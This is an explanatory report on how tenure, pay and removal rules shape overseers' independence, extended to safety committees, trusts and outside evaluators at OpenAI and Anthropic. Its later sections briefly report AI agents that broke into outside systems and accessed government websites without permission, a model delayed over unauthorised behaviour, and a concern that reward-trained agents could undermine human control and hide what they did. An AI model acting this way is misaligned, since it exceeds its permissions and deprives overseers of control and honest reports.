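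Other research is mixed on whether long service makes directors more lenient. *Do Directors Have a Use-By Date?* cites Vafeas, who found that the longest-serving directors were more likely to have ties to management, and Beasley, who found that longer service made fraud less likely. An independent newcomer may also fail to recognise bad loans. The paper cites evidence that, before the crisis, financial companies specialising in subprime lending had directors with less experience on the board than those that avoided it.

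Huang and Hilary's results suggest why the findings conflict. Long tenure did more harm where the chief executive was powerful, such as a founder or one who also chaired the board, while short tenure did more harm where outsiders had trouble getting information. The second result resembles the finding that mandated outside directors helped only where information was easy to get. A single limit will therefore be too short for some companies and too long for others. Many countries set one anyway, though usually a soft one. A British company should explain why a director who has served more than nine years still counts as independent, and a French director loses that status after twelve.

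### Mixing old and new directors

A board whose directors all joined nine years ago has the same average tenure as one where half joined last year and half have served for 17 years. Li and Wahid (2018), in *Director Tenure Diversity and Board Monitoring Effectiveness*, instead compared boards by how much their directors' tenures varied, using 13,903 yearly observations of US companies from 2000 to 2012. Where tenures varied more, a chief executive's dismissal depended more on the company's results. Companies whose audit committees had more varied tenures had to correct their accounts less often, and pay committees with more varied tenures were less likely to overpay the chief executive.

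These results fit March's simulation, in which a small, steady intake of recruits kept an organisation's beliefs from becoming uniform. But the small-group research that Li and Wahid review suggests that members can become a cohesive team within ten weeks to six months. If boards became cohesive that quickly, a newcomer would stop making a difference within a year of joining. The findings on dismissals and pay suggest that the effect lasts longer, or that boards keep renewing it by recruiting every year or two.

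Li and Wahid found no evidence that the better-monitored companies earned higher returns for shareholders, and very little that they made higher profits. They could not rule out that better-run companies both recruit steadily and monitor well, and left readers to decide whether the relationship was causal. Huang and Hilary's curve hardly changed when they allowed for differences in tenure within a board, so the average tenure and the spread of tenures probably both matter.

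### Inspectors who come back

An inspector's familiarity with a factory may matter more than a director's with a company, because the inspector's main job is to find faults. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supplied large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations if they had audited the same factory before. They also reported fewer when the factory, rather than the brand it supplied, paid for the audit, which agrees with the Gujarat experiment.

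Factories may fix problems between visits, which would lower the count for any auditor. The useful comparison is therefore between a returning auditor and one who is new to a factory that others have already inspected. Even then, an auditor who reports fewer violations may be more lenient or may understand the factory better. Someone who knows that a blocked exit leads to a disused storeroom might reasonably leave it out. Nobody sent a second team to recount the violations, as Duflo and colleagues did with pollution.

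Huang and Hilary cite several studies in which the quality of financial audits improved during an auditor's first years with a client and then declined, though some older studies found only improvement and others only decline. Rotating inspectors therefore has a drawback, since each new one needs time to learn where to look, and a factory's managers know this.

### Keeping the post

A short term makes an overseer easier to replace, but also makes her worry sooner about what happens when it ends. Leaver (2009), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, studied the commissions that set electricity prices in US states. An electricity company knows its own costs, so if a commissioner cuts its rates too far, it complains loudly and makes her look incompetent. If she lets it charge too much, its customers probably never find out. A commissioner who cares about her reputation therefore does best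 to leave the company alone.

When costs are falling, a utility keeps the savings unless regulators review its rates. Leaver found that commissions whose members served shorter terms began fewer rate reviews, and that households in those states paid more for electricity. The states chose the length of these terms, so those with short ones may have differed in other ways, such as having more powerful utilities. Still, frequent reappointment seems to have led regulators to favor whoever would complain most loudly, which contradicts the common idea that it keeps them on the public's side.

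Trial judges in Pennsylvania serve ten years and then face a retention election, in which voters decide only whether to keep them. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, examined 22,095 sentences from the 1990s for aggravated assault, rape and robbery. They expected voters to pay little attention to judges most of the time, but to notice when someone who had received a light sentence committed another crime. Hardly anyone notices when a sentence is too long. Judges became more punitive as their elections approached, and Huber and Gordon attributed at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of imprisonment to this effect. That is an average of 30 to 45 days per case, although most of it would have fallen on people sentenced in the years just before an election.

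This is fairly strong evidence, because the electoral calendar is fixed years in advance and is unrelated to the crimes that come before a judge. Different judges also face election in different years, so a general rise in severity can't explain the pattern. The timing also helps to separate pressure from persuasion. A judge who had come to share tougher colleagues' views would keep giving long sentences after the election, while one who was worried about losing would return to shorter sentences once she had won.

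### The next job

Regulators often leave for private firms, and critics fear that they go easy on future employers. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) traced the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured how aggressive a case was by the share of investors' losses that the SEC recovered, whether criminal charges followed and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Overall, lawyers who later joined private law firms had been more aggressive than those who didn't, though some subgroups showed signs of leniency.

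A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants someone who knows how the SEC wins, and an SEC lawyer can best show this knowledge by winning. Clients also pay more for a defence when they fear the regulator. But the firms may have hired the best lawyers, who would have won large settlements even without the prospect of a private job. In that case, banning SEC lawyers from moving to these firms would not make them tougher or softer, but it might discourage good lawyers from joining the SEC.

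The study leaves out cases that the SEC never filed, and a lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could more safely let an investigation lapse than lose in court. The study also concerns jobs at law firms, which profit from strict enforcement. An official who hopes to work for the regulated company has different incentives, since the company would prefer weaker enforcement.

Company directors seem to face worse incentives than these lawyers. A director's next board seat usually depends on people who know the chief executive or are chief executives themselves, and the surveys of directors found that flattery helped their careers more than exercising control did.

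### What protection from dismissal does

Limits on dismissal protect a member during her term, whereas a long term only postpones the question of reappointment. The effect of losing protection from dismissal would depend on how much of the term remains. Suppose a commissioner values each remaining year in office at 1 and casting an honest dissent at 0.5, and that each dissent carries a 10% risk of dismissal. With six years left, dissenting has an expected loss of 0.6, which exceeds its value to her, so she votes with the majority. With four years left, the expected loss is 0.4, so she dissents. Her record would show a cautious newcomer who grew bolder, although her views had stayed the same. The pressure on a Pennsylvania judge instead grows during her term, because an election matters more to her as it gets closer.

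*Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), the Supreme Court's ruling on Trump's firings at the Federal Trade Commission, struck down the requirement that a president have cause, such as neglect of duty, to dismiss commissioners. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the commission exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them for penalties. The constitution gives that power to the president, Roberts reasoned, so the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises it for him.

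The decision directly concerns only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of commissions with similar powers at will. The Court left open whether Congress can protect judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court. It also noted that some bodies Congress creates have no executive power, and contrasted the power to sue with powers that are only "of an investigative and informative nature". A body that could investigate and publish, but not punish, might therefore keep its protection.

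The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled 5 to 4 to uphold removal protection for Federal Reserve governors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority relied on the history of early national banks, which the founders had kept free of political interference. Before removing a governor, the president must now tell her what she is accused of and let her respond. Lisa Cook, whom Trump had tried to remove over alleged mortgage fraud, stays in office while lower courts decide whether he had sufficient cause. The Court did not fully define sufficient cause but said it must be substantial.

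A new president who can dismiss commissioners at will can replace a majority as soon as the Senate confirms the nominees, instead of waiting years for enough seats to fall vacant. New overseers as a group will therefore find it easier to change the commission's decisions, but each will have less freedom to disagree with the president who appointed them.

The FTC case shows that the effects of removing members may barely appear in votes. When Trump took office in January 2025, the commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. Its Democratic chair resigned a few weeks later, as is customary, leaving two members from each party. Trump could have had a majority as soon as the Senate confirmed one more Republican, so firing the two remaining Democrats gave him control of decisions only a little sooner. In a median-voter model, the firings had no effect after that. But the commission also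 lost the members most likely to ask its staff awkward questions and publish dissents.

Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) concluded that the ruling effectively ends the requirement that the FTC include both parties. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond by requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority that includes at least one minority-party vote. The president could still fire the member who withheld that vote, so a supermajority rule would protect dissent only if the Senate refused to confirm a more compliant replacement and the commission could not act while the seat was empty.

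Roberts argued that protection from the president never gave anyone independence from politics, because commissioners whom the president can't remove still need money and laws from Congress. He quoted an article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices, which said that insulating officials from the president tends to increase Congress's authority over them. Moe's finding that presidents, congressional committees and courts all influenced the National Labor Relations Board supports part of this. Protection may still have an effect, since a commissioner who has to please several institutions may have more freedom than one who has to please a single person with the power to fire her. The majority also regarded accountability to an elected president as a benefit, a view that will make sense to anyone who thinks a commission is badly run.

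There is very little evidence on what protection does by itself. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) found that industrial countries with more legally independent central banks had lower inflation. In developing countries the law made no such difference, but inflation was higher where governors lost their posts more often. Perhaps legal protection helps only where governments respect it. But high inflation also gets governors fired, and countries that dislike inflation may be more likely to pass such laws. Immigration judges had little protection and their denial rates rose, but the recent dismissals coincided with new precedents, so the rise doesn't isolate the effect of weak protection. The FTC and the Federal Reserve now operate under different rules, but they already differed in so many ways that comparing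 them won't settle the question either.

The table sets out what each rule probably does and how good the evidence is.

| Rule | Expected effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive influences who joins the board | Dismissal depends less on results, pay is higher, and innovation may increase | Moderate: similar findings in large samples, but successful chief executives also get friendlier boards |
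| A regulator, not the audited firm, assigns and pays auditors | More honest reports and less pollution | Strong for Gujarat: a randomised trial, though it changed several rules together |
| Directors serve for many years | Company value rises until average tenure is about 8 to 10 years, then falls | Moderate for the existence of a decline, weak for its exact timing |
| Directors join at different times | Stricter monitoring of chief executives, with little sign of higher profits | Fairly weak: correlations that may reflect better-run companies |
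| The same auditor returns to a factory | Fewer reported violations | Moderate: a very large sample, but no independent count of violations |
| Regulators serve short terms | Fewer decisions that a well-informed industry would attack | Fairly weak: states chose their own rules |
| Judges face retention elections | Longer sentences as the vote approaches | Fairly strong: the dates are fixed in advance |
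| Regulators may later join law firms | Tougher enforcement in the cases they bring | Fairly weak: firms may hire the best lawyers, and dropped cases are missing |
| Overseers have protection from dismissal | Slower change after an election and more open dissent | Weak: mostly theory and comparisons between countries |

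## Safety boards at AI developers

Nobody has randomly assigned safety boards to AI developers, and there are too few developers to compare those with a board to those without one. The boards also meet in private and publish very little. Their histories can show that an outcome is possible, such as a board losing a dispute with the company's staff, but not how often it happens or what the same company would have done under other overseers.

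### How OpenAI's staff reversed a board decision

In November 2023 a nonprofit board of six controlled OpenAI. Two of its members were the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the president, Greg Brockman. On 17 November the other four used their legal power to dismiss Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed it. Altman was back in his job within five days of his dismissal.

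Helen Toner, another of the four, resigned from the board. Infobae reports that when a podcast host asked her in November 2026 whether she would do the same again, she said that of course she would, and that the directors had known it would be painful.

In the median-voter model, four votes out of six decide the outcome, because the model leaves out the people who have to carry out the decision. Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model fits this case better, because in it a chief executive's power depends on how much the company would lose by replacing him. The four directors who voted to remove Altman may have thought he was replaceable, but removing him would also have meant losing staff they could not replace. Many employees also had money at stake, since a planned sale of their shares valued the company at about $86 billion.

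Altman's dismissal may not have been about safety, although people often describe the episode as a defeat for safety oversight. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the directors dismissed Altman because trust between them and him had broken down, not because they were concerned about product safety or the pace of development. The full review remains private.

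The episode is a poor guide to what staff would do if a board stopped a dangerous model, because the four directors gave employees almost no reasons for dismissing a popular boss. A committee that explained why it was delaying a risky release might win the support of many employees, especially now that hundreds at OpenAI have signed a petition for slower AI development.

### A safety committee without the chief executive

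OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member, and gave it 90 days to review the company's safety processes. An overseer who also runs the company has little reason to find fault with it, and colleagues may hesitate to criticise him to his face. Altman left the committee that September. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) says the committee then became an independent committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel.

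Of the four directors who dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat on the board. His new colleagues may have absorbed him, or he may have been the most sceptical member of the committee, but outsiders cannot tell without voting records.

The committee can delay a release over safety concerns until OpenAI has dealt with them. Company leaders brief the committee on safety tests of major models, and it has regular contact with the safety teams. Like most company directors, its members therefore depend largely on the people whose decisions they check for information. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how long members would serve or who could remove them.

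A year later, the attorneys general of California and Delaware gave the committee some outside protection. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. O'Brien (2025) reports in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that the attorneys general made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that allowed this. OpenAI promised that safety would come before financial considerations in decisions about safety and security. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board and may also attend every meeting of the company's board and see the information it receives about safety.

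Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But they probably made those powers harder to take away. Before the agreements, OpenAI's board, which created the committee, could presumably have weakened it by a simple vote. Doing so now would risk a dispute with two attorneys general.

When O'Brien asked whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. This secrecy may help members speak freely. When the Federal Reserve began publishing transcripts, its newer members took fewer risks in debate, and safety experts could become similarly cautious if they knew that journalists would read their doubts. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether the committee is strict or idle. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode and a sharp critic of OpenAI,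 called Kolter a good choice and said he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire its own staff. He also thought the commitments might have little effect in practice.

OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. The only account that links the committee to the model is a self-published article by a Chinese technology outlet, CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), which is weak evidence. It reports that the committee had the final say on new models, including Astra. If that is right, the committee cleared Astra or at least chose not to stop it, but there is no account of a vote or any conditions. The article also reports that Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into outside computer systems, and that OpenAI did not answer questions about his position.

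### Paul Christiano's seat

Christiano joined the committee on 9 September 2026, about a week after Astra's release. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies whether AI models could threaten the people who make them. He is an outsider with many ties to the insiders, and Westphal and Milton's survey suggests that such ties will make the insiders more likely to listen to him.

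Christiano wrote in his statement that he thinks the danger is close because companies may soon automate AI research, with each improvement in AI providing more and better AI researchers for the next. He added that companies train agents to get as much reward as they can, which may lead the agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done. He joined because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion", and wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices. He wants developers to slow down when necessary, share evidence about risk and work towards common standards.

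In a footnote he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, while stressing that these were subjective beliefs. Together, the two figures imply that the yearly risk rises. A 96% chance of getting through the first year and an 85% chance of getting through all three mean that the chance of getting through the last two, given the first, is

0.85 / 0.96 ≈ 0.89,

which corresponds to a risk of nearly 6% in each of those two years. New judges and directors often wait before they press their views. Someone who holds these estimates has much less reason to spend his first two years building goodwill.

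When O'Brien described the committee in 2025, it had four members. If all four still serve, Christiano is one of five and needs two of them for a majority. Suppose they all start out against him, and he has the same 14% chance of winning over each one as the judge in the earlier calculation. He would then get his majority about 10% of the time, less often than that judge but more often than a lone reformer on a board of nine. The assumption is probably too gloomy, since he wrote that the other members' seriousness about these risks encouraged him. (A new member also has good reason to be polite about his colleagues.)

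Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano is an observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the commercial arm, and has no vote there. The role could still be quite useful. Mandated outside directors improved companies' performance only where they could get information easily, and as an observer Christiano hears what managers tell the company's directors. He also understands the technology well enough to notice what the managers leave out.

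The seat may matter more because the committee's clearest power, delaying a model's release, does not match his main worry. OpenAI could automate its research with a model it never releases, and the attack on Hugging Face also began in an internal test. The committee oversees the processes that guide development as well as deployment, but OpenAI's 2024 announcement did not mention a power to stop a training run.

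Raj also describes Christiano as a technology adviser to the US government. Westphal and Khanna found that directors who opposed the chief executive on one board were treated coldly on others. Christiano's government role doesn't depend on other technology companies inviting him onto their boards, so he has less to fear from such treatment. But he may feel less free to call for a slowdown if the officials he advises oppose one.

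### Pauses in training and a delayed model

OpenAI paused some training both before and after Christiano arrived. The August entry in this timeline comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Axios reporting from the time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who reportedly decided |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in training that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned run stays on hold until 28 August. | OpenAI |
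| Early September | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra. | The SSC reportedly had the final say |
| 9 September | Christiano joins the SSC. | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Week of 21 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models. | OpenAI |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it is delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. | OpenAI, after its researchers raised concerns |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use. | OpenAI |

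Christiano can't have caused the August pauses, at least not as a member of the committee. They also make it harder to credit him with the September pause, because the company had already shown that it would pause training after a serious incident. The September pause came just after OpenAI disclosed another such incident, in which its agents exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without permission (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

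The August pause had a fixed length, but when OpenAI paused again in September, it said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A stricter committee might have insisted on this condition, but managers who had seen their August measures fail might have too.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test of oversight, because the committee has the power to hold back a model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to balance against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont mentions no role for the committee in the delay or the September pause.

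The committee may have influenced the decision without voting on this model. In 2024 OpenAI announced that it would define launch criteria for its models in a safety framework that the committee would approve. If Jain's team was still applying such criteria, the members who had approved them months or years earlier helped to stop the model. Christiano would then deserve little credit for this delay, but might deserve some for a later one.

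According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI wrote on 18 November that it had delayed a model to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. Seven weeks later, it released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. These dates don't show whether the newer model met criteria that its predecessor had failed, as a safety committee would want, or whether OpenAI relaxed the criteria and released a model with similar faults.

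Delaying a model's release also leaves open how the company uses it internally. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models were more capable and harder to control than anything on the market, and that the companies were discussing whether to keep future models in the laboratory. Anthropic pointed out in response that keeping a system inside the company doesn't remove the risk.

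### Three dismissed researchers write to the committee

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, during its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on an agreement to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that humans can check what a model is planning. Wang had supported the petition for slower development, which 394 OpenAI employees signed.

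Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes how OpenAI investigated three of its researchers. After a news site reported on the design of Astra, the company suspected them of leaking secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in their chats with him. A week later, managers called them into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

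The researchers wrote to the SSC and two other OpenAI bodies and published the letter on 8 October. They denied being the source of the leak. Balesni wrote that he had removed sensitive details from anything he shared and had kept his managers informed. Wang admitted accidentally opening a sensitive email to an executive, but wrote that she had reported it within minutes and had earlier asked the company to remove her access to the inbox. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company, to avoid changes that make models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

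OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It agreed that keeping models open to monitoring would take an industry-wide commitment, and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* contains the full reply.

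Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company whose designs are worth billions has good reason to dismiss people who leak them, and it may be unable to give details without revealing more. Anthropic also forbids its employees to share model architectures with METR. But the researchers say they never got a written explanation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said on X that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him only that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thought that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, and noted that people still at OpenAI had said nothing.

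The news coverage of the dispute mentions no reply from the committee. The committee may have questioned managers in private, which is how it handles its other business. Managers normally settle employment disputes, and a committee that reopened every dismissal would be taking over their job. But this dispute affected the committee's own supply of information, because Balesni had discussed his proposal with a board member, and directors depend on employees like him to learn what the official briefings leave out.

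OpenAI's motive makes little difference to this. If staff believe that talking to outsiders or directors could get them fired, they will say less, even if the belief is false. Suppose 20 employees know of a serious flaw, and each has a 10% chance of telling someone on the committee. The chance that at least one of them tells is 88%, but it falls to 46% if fear reduces each person's chance to 3%. Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise concerns. However, he is a party to the dispute, and OpenAI insists that its researchers argue about safety every day.

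The number of employees who can see a problem also matters. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI denied this, according to an update to the original story in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Both sides agree that separate leaders now handle areas such as biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI said they all report to Jain. Specialists may do better work under this arrangement, but fewer people may be able to tell the committee how the risks relate to each other.

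The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to stop working with METR, but in November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that they give less access than Altman had promised.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic put its main safety overseers outside the board, in the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust owns a special class of shares, Class T, whose only purpose is to let it elect and remove certain directors. It has no say in whether a particular model goes on sale. When Anthropic announced the arrangement in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), it expected the trustees to deal with extreme risks and leave ordinary business to the board.

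There are meant to be five trustees, none with a financial stake in Anthropic, much like the auditors in Gujarat who no longer depended on the factories for their fees. But Anthropic's board appointed the first five, including Christiano, after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, in consultation with Anthropic. If a company picks people it finds agreeable, and they pick others like themselves, the trust could stay compliant for decades without the company pressuring anyone, though it could equally stay stubborn if the first five were stubborn.

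Trustees serve one-year terms, but only the other trustees vote on who stays, so they have less to fear from the company than state electricity commissioners had from utilities. A trustee should be fairly safe after angering the company, but could lose the seat within a year for irritating the other trustees. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported the most recent appointment, in October 2026, and expected Anthropic's planned public share sale to put more pressure on the whole structure.

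The Trust gained the right to fill four of the board's seven seats in 2026, but one of the four was empty in early October. The Trust's directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The other three directors were the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. If the two groups disagreed, the vote would be three to three, and the chief executive would break the tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trustees could give their directors a majority by filling the empty seat.

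The trustees also can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. They would have to find four directors willing to do it, or replace directors with people who would agree to it. That takes time, and the directors might refuse because they have their own judgement and legal duties. Accounts differ on whether the Trust can block other decisions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says it can stop company decisions, but Anthropic's 2023 description mentions only a right to notice of major changes.

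Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since its founding in 2021, so by the measure of Coles and colleagues, four of the six directors in October were co-opted. That 67% share is well above the 47% average in their sample. But the trustees appointed three of the four, so the findings on co-opted boards may not apply to Anthropic, unless the company's advice to the trustees amounts to choosing the directors.

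In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic disclosed that Daniela Amodei would sit on the committee that handles nominations and corporate governance. Stock exchange rules normally require this committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt under a rule meant for companies with one dominant owner, because the Trust controls the board. The same control that makes part of the board more independent therefore allows this committee to be less so. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* also reports that Narasimhan and Liddell are the members of the board's safety and risk committee.

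Neither of them is an AI researcher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body. Whether that is a fault depends on what such directors are meant to do. Someone like Christiano can question a safety test in detail, while Narasimhan has run a company whose products need a regulator's approval and may be less inclined to treat a delay as a disaster. A board with both kinds of experience would probably be better than one with only one.

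### Who can overrule the Trust

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and built in ways to change it. The trustees and the other stockholders can amend it by agreement, and before the Trust gained its majority, the trustees and the directors could too. A large enough majority of stockholders can also amend it without the trustees' consent, and the share required grows over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The company's lawyers reasonably argued that few designs of this kind are right the first time, and that if nobody could overrule the trustees, the company would be stuck with them even if they turned out to be foolish or corrupt.

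Critics replied that a power others can take away is of little use in a crisis. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that investors might be able to override the trustees, and criticized Anthropic for not publishing the terms that would settle the question. In October 2026, loops examined the company's charter and found no such override, so the mechanism had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

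Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) disclosed a new share, Class F, that would shift power from investors to the founders. It would give the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of directors other than the Trust's. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each remaining founder has one vote on how to use that share. Class E gives other employees a vote on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

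If he is right, Anthropic has given a formal role to much the same coalition that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. OpenAI's staff had no votes and had to threaten to leave, whereas Anthropic's staff and founders could win a dispute with the trustees under the company's own rules. Supporters can answer that the staff and founders know the most about the technology, care most about the mission, and would be harder for outside investors to buy off. But the trustees' main purpose is to act when the people running the company are wrong, and staff who own shares may be slow to accept this.

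*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic completed its share sale in November 2026 and expected to keep about $117 billion from it and a simultaneous private sale. The buyers included Google and the chip supplier Broadcom. Public investors can't outvote the founders, so they could put pressure on the company only through the share price, which affects the value of employees' holdings and how cheaply the company can raise more money. The trustees own no shares, so they have no personal reason to worry about the price.

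Once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, the board will split into three groups of similar size, with staggered three-year terms. On a board of seven, anyone trying to win four seats, whether to take over the board or to reform it, would then need at least two rounds of elections.

It is too early to say how the Trust affects Anthropic's conduct. In February 2026 the company rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone lets less careful ones overtake it, while critics can reply that a pledge to pause would matter only when competitors were close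 behind.

The change came before the Trust gained its majority, so it does not show what a board with that majority would allow. The trustees had already chosen some directors, but Anthropic has not published how those directors voted or what advice the trustees gave. After the Trust gained its majority, Anthropic delayed a stage of training to strengthen safety and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access, Exame reports. Anthropic had also just had serious incidents of its own. As with OpenAI's pauses, nothing public connects these decisions to the new overseers.

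### Boards that can only advise

Google's council of outside advisers on AI ethics lasted about nine days. The company announced its eight members on 26 March 2019 and planned four meetings that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned, and on 4 April Google cancelled the council before it had met.

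Google had chosen every member of the council, which had no power to stop anything, so closing it removed no formal check on the company. The closure is also weak evidence about whether such advice works. A council made up only of people Google's staff liked might have been less useful, since experiments by Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale suggest that outsiders make a group think harder. Employees could reply that James would have been advising on products that affected the people she had spoken against. Staff defeated an overseer here as well, and because the council had no legal standing, they didn't even have to threaten to leave.

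Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. Its members included specialists in civil liberties, policing and computer science. In its first report, in June 2019, the board recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell the feature. The board influenced the company's decision even though it had no vote. But the advice was fairly easy to follow, because Axon was not yet selling the feature and its managers doubted that it was accurate enough.

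In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against letting police test drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones for schools. Nine of the 12 board members resigned, and Axon paused the project at about the same time.

The threat of resignation gives advisers some of the power that employees have, because a company that appoints a board to reassure the public looks worse when its members resign. But advisers can resign only once, whereas a trustee or committee member with formal power can reject one product and stay to review the next. Axon lost its most determined critics just as they got what they wanted. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, which the board had persuaded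 the company to give up.

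## External evaluators and regulators of AI developers

Outside evaluators of AI developers have less formal power than a safety committee, because they can't delay a model's release. They can find faults that a company's own staff missed and tell the public about them, but only as far as the company gives them access and lets them publish. Public regulators can also demand documents, impose fines or sue. Most of the laws that give them these powers over advanced AI took effect only in 2025 or later.

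### What METR can see and publish at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI developer with access close to that of an employee. METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, described its early tests of unreleased models as informal pilots in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* and wrote that it had no formal access commitments from the companies. Anthropic later announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access.

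Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may tell them anything they would tell a colleague working on the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about its architecture leaking because evaluators may also work for other developers. The six therefore do not share their work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

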